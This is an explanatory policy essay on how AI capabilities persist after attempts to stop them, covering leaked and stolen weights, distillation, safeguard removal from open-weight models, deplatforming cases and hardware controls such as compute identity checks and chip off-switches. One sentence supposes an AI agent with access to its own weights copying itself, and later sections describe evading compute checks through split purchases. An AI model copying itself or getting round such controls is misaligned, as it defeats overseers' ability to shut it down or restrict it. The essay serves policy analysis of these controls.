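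Retention of 80% over two years means losing an average of about 0.9% of that group each month, and retention of 67% means losing about 1.7%. At those rates, a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff would lose about 9 to 17 people a month. Departures cluster, though, because colleagues follow each other, as several did when Zoph went from Thinking Machines to OpenAI.

### If a leading laboratory closed

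Suppose a government closes a leading AI laboratory in California overnight. The laboratory has 1,000 technical staff and rents most of its computing power. The order ends the company's operations but does not restrict its employees or the sale of its assets. The table gives rough guesses of what could reach rivals, informed by the cases above but not taken from any source.

| | Within a month | Within a year |
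|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300–600 have accepted offers; 100–300 have started work | 700–900 work for rivals or new companies |
| Code | Almost none legally, apart from what people can rewrite from memory | Most of the useful methods, rewritten or licensed |
| Weights | None legally, unless a licence already exists; a thief could have them within days | All of them, if a sale or licence goes through |
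| Compute | 10–30% of the rented chips | Most of the rented chips, and some owned data centres |

The staff estimate is lower than the nine in ten who threatened to leave OpenAI, because signing a letter is quicker than changing jobs. Foreign employees on the most common skilled-work visa would generally have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Several rivals would be bidding for the staff at once, so the team would probably scatter and lose some of the shared habits that the CMA thought Microsoft had gained by hiring Inflection's people together.

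Transferring model weights legally would be slow because the parties would have to establish who owns them, agree on a price and approve the sale. Microsoft settled the Inflection licence alongside the hiring, but the creditors and investors of a laboratory that has shut down might argue for months while its model fell further behind competitors' models. Compute would face fewer obstacles, since a cloud provider that has lost a tenant wants to replace it quickly and other laboratories are usually short of chips.

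The closure might slow the field as a whole only a little. Suppose that the laboratory had a fifth of the field's staff and chips, that a fifth of these are back in use after a month and four-fifths after a year, and that output is proportional to both. The field's output is then down 20% on the first day, 16% after a month and 4% after a year. If recovery is steady in between, the field loses about 1.3 months of normal work over the year. The loss might be larger, since people who are changing jobs and learning a new codebase are not very productive.

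On these figures, a government that wanted to slow AI development would have delayed it by less than two months and strengthened the rivals that carried on. For a longer delay, it would also have to keep the chips idle, which means dealing with a handful of cloud providers and data-centre owners rather than a thousand people with job offers.

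## LLaMA and other weights that cannot be recalled

After a laboratory is shut down, its staff need weeks to start work elsewhere, but its models' weights can spread around the world within hours. The best-known case began on 24 February 2023, when Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Most leading developers kept the weights of their newest models private and let outsiders use the models only through a website or an *API*, which lets other programs send requests to the developer's servers. Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA's weights and run them on their own machines. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, that Meta decided case by case, and that the licence covered only noncommercial research.

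On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. Other links soon followed, and somebody proposed adding one to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to CyberScoop. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it defended its way of sharing models with researchers. It had no plans to stop its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

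Meta also began sending takedown requests. An early one targeted a GitHub repository (a project's folder of files), which soon went offline. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, targeted llama-dl, a GitHub project for downloading LLaMA. Other users had copied the project, and Meta's agent alleged that most of the copies also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

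The takedown was thorough, but llama-dl mattered fairly little because it was only a short program that fetched the weights from somewhere else. Removing it made the weights harder to find without deleting them. People were also sharing the weights through BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file can send pieces of it to others. BitTorrent has no central server to switch off, and a file stays available as long as the participants still hold all the pieces between them.

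In June 2023 two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They asked what Meta had done to track and limit the spread of the leaked model. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note for a swindler posing as someone's son in trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. Less than five months after the leak, Meta had stopped trying to restrict its models to researchers, and nobody can know how much a longer campaign against the copies would have achieved.

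### Why deletion does not reach copies

A developer that offers a model only through an API can switch it off, because the weights never leave its servers. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users excessively, OpenAI put everyone back on the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If OpenAI deleted its page there, new users would have to look elsewhere, but anyone who already had a copy could keep running it without contacting OpenAI.

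In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

Even if a publisher removes a model quickly, some copies will probably survive. Suppose 20 people download the model before it is removed, and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting their copy if asked. The chance that all 20 delete it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one copy survives. With 100 people, survival is almost certain. Anyone with a surviving copy can upload it again. The return time is then close to zero, because people who already have copies never have to stop using the model.

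### Hardware and upkeep

It does not follow that a release is irreversible in every sense that matters. Running a copy takes a lot of memory. A model with N billion weights, each stored in b bits, needs about

N × b / 8 gigabytes

for the weights alone. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights of 16 bits each, which comes to 130 gigabytes, more than any single Nvidia A100 chip could hold. Users soon found that they could round each weight to 4 bits without making the model much worse, and this reduced it to about 33 gigabytes. Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama* describes how they got the largest version running on one A100 and the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook.

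Current models can be far larger. A leaked copy of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and running it would require at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company could rent those easily enough, but a hobbyist could not run the model at home. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. Copies of a very large model's weights may therefore survive a takedown, but most of the people who hold them may be unable to run the model.

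A copy also needs some upkeep. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and someone has to keep it working with newer software and chips. Volunteers will do this for a popular model, but they have little reason to once a better model has overtaken it.

### How quickly people abandon a model

The best evidence on this comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which collected the records of all 1.12 million models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change to a model's files. Only 8.5% of the models had attracted any comments or proposals. Activity on those models lasted an average of 43 days, counting stray comments from individual users and bots, and involved an average of about two participants.

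Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments and contributors both fell steeply in the 50 days after the first comment, then settled at a low level. Activity nearly always declined in communities of more than 100 contributors too, and more steadily than in small ones. Successful open-source software projects usually show the opposite pattern, because their users keep improving the same code, whereas few outsiders can improve a finished set of weights.

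The people did not disappear, though. Choksi and colleagues followed models made for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own chips, and found that bursts of discussion moved from one new release to the next. They call such groups nomadic and found similar patterns among people interested in art, finance and role-playing. Hugging Face as a whole had almost nine times as many comments in the last three months of the data as in the first three.

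These figures measure discussion, which is a poor proxy for use. Many commenters were asking for help getting a model to run, and people who already have it running have less reason to comment. Much of the conversation also takes place on Discord and Reddit, which the study did not cover. Discussion of a model on Hugging Face could therefore stop while thousands of people or companies still relied on it.

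Choksi and colleagues also found exceptions. Among the most persistent communities were one around Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and another around OrangeMix, an image generator whose creator acknowledged that many of the models merged into it used leaked weights. So leaked weights can outlast most of those that developers released deliberately, and can survive by being merged into other models.

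Obsolescence reduces the use of a particular model but does much less to remove its abilities from the world, because people usually leave a model for a better one. In the terms used for companies and staff, this is replacement rather than reconstitution. Whether it is an improvement depends on the new model. If newer models refuse some harmful request, people who want to make it have a reason to keep the old model or strip the safeguards from a new one, and they don't need a large community around the model to use it. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that thousands of open text models are available with safeguards disabled.

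### Chinese models inside American companies

Companies may also abandon a model more slowly than hobbyists do. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to Smalley's (2026) summary in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairs warned that removing the models once they take root will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

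The chairs' foreword is less definite about AI. The years and billions refer to removing telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. The chairs write that replacing AI models "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

DoorDash's account to the committees supports the shorter estimate. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It thought that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Both answers are compatible with the Hugging Face findings. Changing models is easy for someone who only sends questions to a model, but slow for a company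 that has adapted the model to its own data and built other software around it. Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Removing the models from the American economy as a whole might still take years, since companies would first have to find them. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, which would make the search much quicker. But three companies are a small sample. The chairs were also arguing for a national effort to build American alternatives, so they had some reason to stress how hard it would be to remove the models later.

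China would also have trouble withdrawing the models. The chairs write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models without any commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so a restriction would deny them new versions, but the versions they already have would keep working.

### Theft

LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had given them to outsiders. Even if a developer keeps its weights private, someone could steal them or train another model to imitate the developer's.

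Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model does, but has good reasons to keep it secret. Fewer people will probably use the stolen model, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. An AI agent with access to its own weights might also make such a copy.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights. They defined five levels of security according to the attackers each should defeat. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, and level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Their near-term advice included keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access, preparing for disloyal staff, and having outsiders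 test the defences. They thought that level 5 was beyond any company at the time and would require help from governments.

Developers have promised some of this. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House that included protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. Several developers have since tied security to ability, requiring stronger protection for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than for a less capable one. Anthropic first applied such a standard in May 2025. It was aimed at criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but did not promise protection against the most capable states. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published two months later, calls for developers to specify which attackers their defences are supposed to stop.

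The gap in these promises matters because a state is the thief most likely to have its own data centres. Measures that could hinder an amateur after a theft, such as denying access to rented chips, would hardly affect such a state. The only dependable way to keep the weights from it is to prevent the theft.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and uses the answers to train the student to respond similarly. This does not involve copying the teacher's weights. The student has different weights and may be weaker, but it can acquire some of the teacher's abilities for far less than they cost to develop.

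In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total. As the senators' letter recounts, the resulting chatbot, Alpaca, gave incorrect and troubling answers, and Stanford soon took it offline. But Stanford had published the examples and the training code, so other people could make much the same model again.

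On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House chairs, citing federal investigations, write that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the American models' answers. Distillation itself is common and legal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

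Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

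The second view seems more plausible, partly because the House Homeland Security Committee's own report also mentions state investment, subsidised compute, and American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories. A student model also needs a capable base, and distillation does not supply the chips or engineers to build one. But none of this shows that distillation contributes little. Only the Chinese developers are in a position to measure its share, by training the same models without the American answers and comparing the results.

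A developer that detects distillation can close the accounts involved. This stops the collection of new answers, which matters more if the teacher is improving quickly, but the answers already collected are ordinary text files and no easier to recall than weights. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports the chairs' worry that models made by unauthorised distillation could reach American users without those safeguards.

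### Limiting the harm after release

Halting downloads still does some good. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute accepts that nobody can roll back an open release, but notes that removing the official copy slows the spread and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. GitHub told NTIA that most things on the internet are obscure, and that a file becomes widely available only when popular sites help people find it. Likewise, among the booter sites that police seized in 2022, those that returned under new addresses drew far fewer visitors.

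Governments and companies can also restrict the hardware. A cloud provider that knows who its customers are and what they run could refuse to host a dangerous model, which would matter most for models too large for a home computer. Such refusals become less effective as chips improve and people find ways to compress models. A licence that forbids certain uses is weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited this.

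Another approach is to block the harm rather than restrict the model. A person who has used an AI to design a pathogen still has to make it, and may need to order DNA from a company that can check what the sequence is for. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, recommend stricter screening of such orders and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and other infrastructure. These defences work equally well whether the attacker used a released, stolen or distilled model. But they are expensive, and there may be no similar checkpoint for harms such as fraud or abusive images, which someone can produce and send without buying anything unusual.

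### Precautions before release

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can easily undo this training in an open-weight model by training it further on a few dozen examples of compliant answers. The UK AI Security Institute warns that current safeguards of this kind can disappear within minutes. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that the user can choose not to run.

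Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to last longer, because a user must then teach the model something it never learned. In experiments by the institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added later. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

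Other results are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. They find that filtering works better overall for broad scientific fields than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be of little use against hacking, because attacking a computer and defending it require largely the same knowledge. A user could also paste the missing information into a question, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have it.

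A developer can test for some of these weaknesses by attacking its own model before releasing it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, which add only a little to the danger if OpenAI was right. OpenAI has no way to correct the mistake if it was wrong.

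Releasing a model in stages gives a developer more time to notice such a mistake, but only if the weights stay on its own servers during the early stages. LLaMA was a staged release of sorts, and the first stage lasted a week because Meta gave approved researchers the weights. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment run by Meta. Either would have made some research harder, since people who study how a model works internally often need its weights, but it would also have let Meta close a misused account.

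Keeping weights private also achieves less if another developer publishes a similar model soon afterwards. The House chairs describe a September 2026 report by an American developer on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions. The developer found that the model could write complete programs for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the chairs, anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

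## Parler, Kiwi Farms and LockBit after losing their hosts

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights still needs a computer to run it, and those who offer the model to the public usually rent computers from a company that can refuse to serve them. The best measurements of the effect of such refusals come from outside AI. Amazon dropped the social network Parler in 2021, several internet companies dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022, and police took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024. Each was back online within five weeks, though not in the same condition.

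### Parler

Parler, a social network popular on the American right, had few rules about what users could post. Many of the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 used it. Within days Apple and Google removed its app from their stores, and Amazon Web Services stopped hosting it, citing violent posts Parler had failed to remove. Parler went offline on 11 January and returned 35 days later, on 15 February. MPR News' *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* (2021) identifies the new host as SkySilk, a company based outside Los Angeles, and describes a site that was slow, closed to new users and apparently unusable on phones.

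Parler had to replace more than its servers. Epik, which also served other far-right sites, supported its domain name. Like other controversial sites, Parler also needed protection against floods of hostile traffic. The Russian-based firm DDoS-Guard supplied this for a time and then stopped, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Parler is relaunching. Can it succeed without Big Tech?* Apple readmitted a modified version of the app in May 2021, and Google readmitted the app in September 2022. The website was back after five weeks, but the app took about four months to return to Apple's store and almost 20 months to return to Google's, which shows that a service that needs several hosts has not fully returned until it has regained or replaced all of them.

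Parler had about 2.3 million daily users in December 2020. Expanded Ramblings' *Parler Statistics and Facts* gives about 40,000 for October 2022, a number it credits to Politico. That is a fall of about 98%, but losing its host probably did not cause all of it. Downloads had already dropped sharply in December 2020 as interest in the presidential election faded, and Donald Trump launched a rival network, Truth Social, in 2022. In April 2023 a new owner closed Parler, saying that a conservative imitation of Twitter was no longer a viable business. It was still offline that December, when Fortune's *Donald Trump-loving social site Parler, offline since April, plans a 'powerful resurgence'* (2023) reported that its next owners intended to relaunch it.

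The shutdown did much less to reduce the kind of activity Amazon objected to. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used data from Americans whom Nielsen pays to let it track their online activity. They compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but hardly used Parler. For each group, they measured how the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the shutdown. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as news of the riot, and leaves an estimate of the shutdown's effect.

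On computers, the daily chance that a Parler user visited Parler fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 10.9 points. On phones, the fall was 17.6 points and the rise 15.9. Across all the fringe networks, the researchers found no significant change, as other networks had replaced Parler almost immediately. The groups were fairly small, with 344 Parler users in total, and the comparison ends when Parler returned, so it doesn't show how many of these users stayed away for good.

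The relaunched Parler also had stricter rules, which it enforced with software and human moderators. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became significantly less toxic, though they shared more links to questionable sources. Some users had moved to other networks, so the internet as a whole may not have become less toxic. SkySilk's chief executive mentioned Parler's new monitoring when he defended hosting the site. Amazon's refusal to host Parler may therefore have done more to change how Parler was run than to stop it operating.

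### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum against hostile traffic. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies what followed and describes it as probably the most extensive industry effort to take down such a site.

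Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms on 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began. The forum turned to DDoS-Guard, which dropped it two days later, and then to DiamWall, which served it until 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September. It returned for about a month, then went offline again from 23 to 29 October after Zayo, one of roughly 15 companies at the top level of the internet's network, blocked it. The operator eventually found routes through other networks, built his own defences against attacks, and hosted the forum with a company he had founded.

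The researchers had copied the forum's public posts for years, collecting 10.1 million dated from January 2013 to December 2022. They also collected 525,000 messages from the forum's channels on the messaging service Telegram, and obtained estimates of visits to its six main web addresses from the analytics company Similarweb. They then took the daily figures for July to December 2022 and compared those before Cloudflare's withdrawal with those after it, using a statistical test that ranks the days and so does not assume the figures follow a bell curve.

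At first the publicity helped Kiwi Farms, as worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold and visits jumped for a few days. During the outages much of the conversation moved to Telegram, but users quickly returned whenever the forum came back online. By the end of the year, posts, threads, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. The most active 9% of members had written about 80% of the posts, and roughly half of them posted again after Cloudflare withdrew, almost as often as before. About 1,500 newcomers also joined, and for the first few weeks their posts were much more toxic than those of existing members.

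Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual members left Kiwi Farms. That probably overstates the campaign's effect, because the count seems to include everyone who had posted since 2013, and many casual members must have stopped years before Cloudflare acted. Daily posts and visits also fell by half, which is better evidence, though the drop may not have lasted. After further attacks and interruptions, the forum at one point regained its earlier level of activity. In mid-2023 it moved mainly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software, and then returned to the open web, where its presence was unstable.

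Supporters of the campaign against Kiwi Farms posted nearly 900 tweets on their busiest day in August, but almost none a few weeks after Cloudflare withdrew. The site's operator, meanwhile, kept repairing it. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off suppliers one at a time is unlikely to work unless someone arrests, legally restrains or deters the person who maintains the site. That may be impossible here, since the operator has publicly denounced crimes committed through the forum.

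Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates, was the nearest thing to a scarce supplier, because only two organisations in the world issue them for dark-web sites. In May 2023, it announced that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates. A day later it postponed the decision, partly because the forum had so few alternatives. That lack of alternatives would also have made a refusal more effective.

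### LockBit

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. LockBit supplied its ransomware to *affiliates*, hackers who carried out the attacks and gave LockBit 20% of any ransom. It also ran a leak site, where it threatened to publish stolen data. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* attributes between 25% and 33% of ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit.

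On 19 February 2024, police from several countries took over LockBit's systems in Operation Cronos. The UK National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports that they obtained the system affiliates used to build and run attacks, the leak site, the ransomware's source code, and more than 1,000 keys that could help victims recover their files. Police also took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine.

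Police then used the leak site against LockBit. They kept its design, including the countdown clocks LockBit had used to threaten victims, but filled the site with information about the group. They listed 193 affiliate accounts, and affiliates who logged in found a personal message saying that police had control and might be in touch. Police also revealed that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes this exposure as a deliberate attempt to break the trust that LockBit's business depended on.

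LockBit opened a new leak site on 24 February, five days after the takeover. The site listed the FBI as its first victim but carried a long statement instead of any FBI files. On criminal forums, people criticised LockBit's operators for failing to fix an old software flaw, and some suggested that its leader was an informer. Trend Micro concluded that LockBit had suffered significant damage, whatever it claimed. Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut* reports sanctions against LockBit's administrators in May 2024 and four more arrests in a later phase of the operation.

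LockBit was still active in 2026, although SC Media reported in its headline that the operation had "dismantled" it. According to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026), the group named 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, and between four and ten a week from early August. SC Media counts more than 2,500 victims between 2020 and the takeover, an average of about 12 a week. The recent figures are LockBit's own unverified claims, though, and the average includes its early years, when it was smaller.

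A second tracker also suggests a modest operation. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* counted 18 posts by the group's current version in the 30 days to 22 August 2026. LockBit has also lost its leading position. *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that a group called Qilin now leads. LockBit therefore re-formed quickly but incompletely, and rivals replaced much of what it used to do. These counts don't measure how much money it still makes.

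### Why a site can return without recovering

LockBit returned seven times faster than Parler, but it still lost its dominant position. As with the booter sites, the time offline is a poor guide to the damage, because a backup restores files but not users, customers or partners, who each have to decide whether to come back. On a social network, each member who leaves gives the rest less reason to stay, because there are fewer people to talk to. Casual users may not bother to look for a new address. Income can fall even further than visits if the service has also lost its app or its way of taking payments.

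Reputation may take longest to restore. LockBit's affiliates risk prison if police obtain the group's records, so after the takeover, working software might not have been enough to persuade them to stay. But when a supplier only refuses service, the operator usually keeps its data and code, and users get no new reason to distrust it. Kiwi Farms' members could even see the refusals as an attack on their community by outsiders.

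These three cases can't prove that seizure and exposure work better than refusal. LockBit's leader had lost access to two major criminal forums before the takeover, and the later arrests and sanctions make it hard to isolate the effect of exposing the affiliates. Seizure also isn't always possible. Police could infiltrate LockBit because it was a criminal enterprise, whereas a cloud provider that objects to a lawful customer can do little more than end the contract.

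An AI company that sells to banks and hospitals might nevertheless resemble LockBit more than Kiwi Farms in depending on its reputation. Its customers choose it partly because they trust it with their data, and many could switch to a competitor. If a regulator published evidence that the company had mishandled that data, moving to another cloud would not win back the customers who left.

### Moving an AI service between clouds

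An AI developer whose cloud provider drops it would have to take several steps before its users could return:

1. **Copy the weights.** A model the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 takes up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 75 minutes. The developer needs a backup elsewhere or continued access to the old host, although copies of open-weight models survive on other people's machines anyway.
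2. **Set up the software.** Other programs load the weights, divide them among chips and queue users' requests. If the new host has the same kind of chip, this might take days. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's, for example, could take weeks or months, because engineers may have to rewrite and test the parts that make the model run fast.
3. **Find suitable chips.** They need enough memory for the weights, and fast connections between them if the model is too large for one chip.
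4. **Find enough of them.** A few chips can run one copy of a model but cannot serve millions of people.
5. **Pay and reconnect.** The developer needs a contract and usually has to commit money in advance. It must also restore accounts, customer data and web addresses, and business customers may want to approve the new host before it handles their data.

If a model is small enough to fit on a laptop, as the 13-billion-weight LLaMA was, its owner could move it in an afternoon without anyone's permission. A cloud provider that refused to host it would therefore achieve almost nothing.

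The fourth step is much harder for a leading model. Suppose a service has 50 million daily users and produces 5,000 *tokens*, or word fragments, for each user every day. That is 250 billion tokens a day, or about 2.9 million a second. If each chip produces 600 tokens a second, the service needs about 4,800 chips on average and perhaps twice as many at busy times. AI agents that work for hours on a task would need far more chips.

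Few companies could supply that many chips at short notice. As of 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Chipmakers could not quickly make up a shortage either. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips and three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated production. Developers also reserve capacity years ahead, as OpenAI did in its seven-year contract with Amazon.

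These contracts make it harder for a newcomer to find spare chips, but they also protect developers that have several suppliers. If one supplier refused to serve OpenAI, the others could keep part of its service running. The service might be slow and closed to new users, as Parler's was on its first day back, rather than completely down. A developer with only one supplier could be offline for months.

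The large cloud providers also have more to lose by refusing an AI developer than they did by refusing Parler. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that dropped a developer it had invested in would lose rental income and reduce the value of its stake.

### Customer identity checks

Kiwi Farms survived partly because it could try another supplier after each refusal. Hosts that wanted to refuse together would need to know who their customers were and which ones other hosts had turned away. Banks already have to identify their customers under *know-your-customer* rules, and several proposals would extend such rules to large purchases of compute.

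In the version Ansari describes, a cloud provider checks a customer's identity, owners, key staff and purpose before selling it large amounts of compute. The provider then adds up the customer's hours of chip time and issues a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. It can do this from billing records, without reading the customer's code or data. If providers also shared a list of banned customers, a company dropped by one provider could not simply open an account with another.

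A US executive order of October 2023 called for American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who used their services to train large models. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari considers the order a useful precedent and thinks identity checks need more engineering but no fundamental research. Providers can already refuse customers under their own contracts, and governments may have emergency powers to make them do so.

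A banned customer could still go to a provider in a country without such rules, or buy its own chips. DDoS-Guard's decision to drop Kiwi Farms shows that foreign companies sometimes also refuse to serve a customer that others have dropped, but an AI developer would be a much more valuable customer than a forum. Export controls on chips limit how much capacity foreign providers can offer, though smugglers can get around them by sending chips through third countries.

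A customer could also avoid the checks by making many small purchases. If the checks applied to anyone renting 1,000 chips or more, a company that wanted 5,000 could rent 500 from each of ten providers. Splitting training this way is inefficient because the chips must constantly exchange information. That obstacle is shrinking, though. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Running a finished model is easier to split because each copy can work independently.

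A shared register of purchases would expose this kind of splitting, but it would also reduce customers' privacy. Developers usually want to keep their plans for new models secret, and their chip purchases are a good indication of those plans. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell compute to developers whose models compete with their own. A government agency could hold the register instead, though some customers would trust it even less.

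### Off-switches inside chips

Identity checks depend on the host's cooperation. A more ambitious proposal would build a way to block use into the chip itself, so that the block would still work if someone stole the chip or moved it abroad. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks to each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs to work properly, such as adding numbers or directing data.

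When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then increases its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops doing its part of the work. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.

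The chip therefore stops unless someone keeps authorising it. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

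This would make stolen chips much less useful, but it would not by itself stop a particular company from moving to another cloud. The licence applies to the chip, regardless of whose model is running on it, so the company can carry on if its new host has valid licences. To prevent that, the authoriser would have to make licences conditional on the host refusing certain customers, which brings back the need for identity checks. The design is also meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, whereas one copy of even a very large model may need only a few dozen.

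Such a switch also could not work soon. Ansari rates it as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a project that began in 2026 would finish between 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would meanwhile keep running for years with few or no such controls.

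Switching off whole chips is also crude. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system and that not every threat calls for one. It proposes slowing AI work instead. A regulator could use this to restrict a model while investigating it, but a dangerous model might still do harm at a slower speed.

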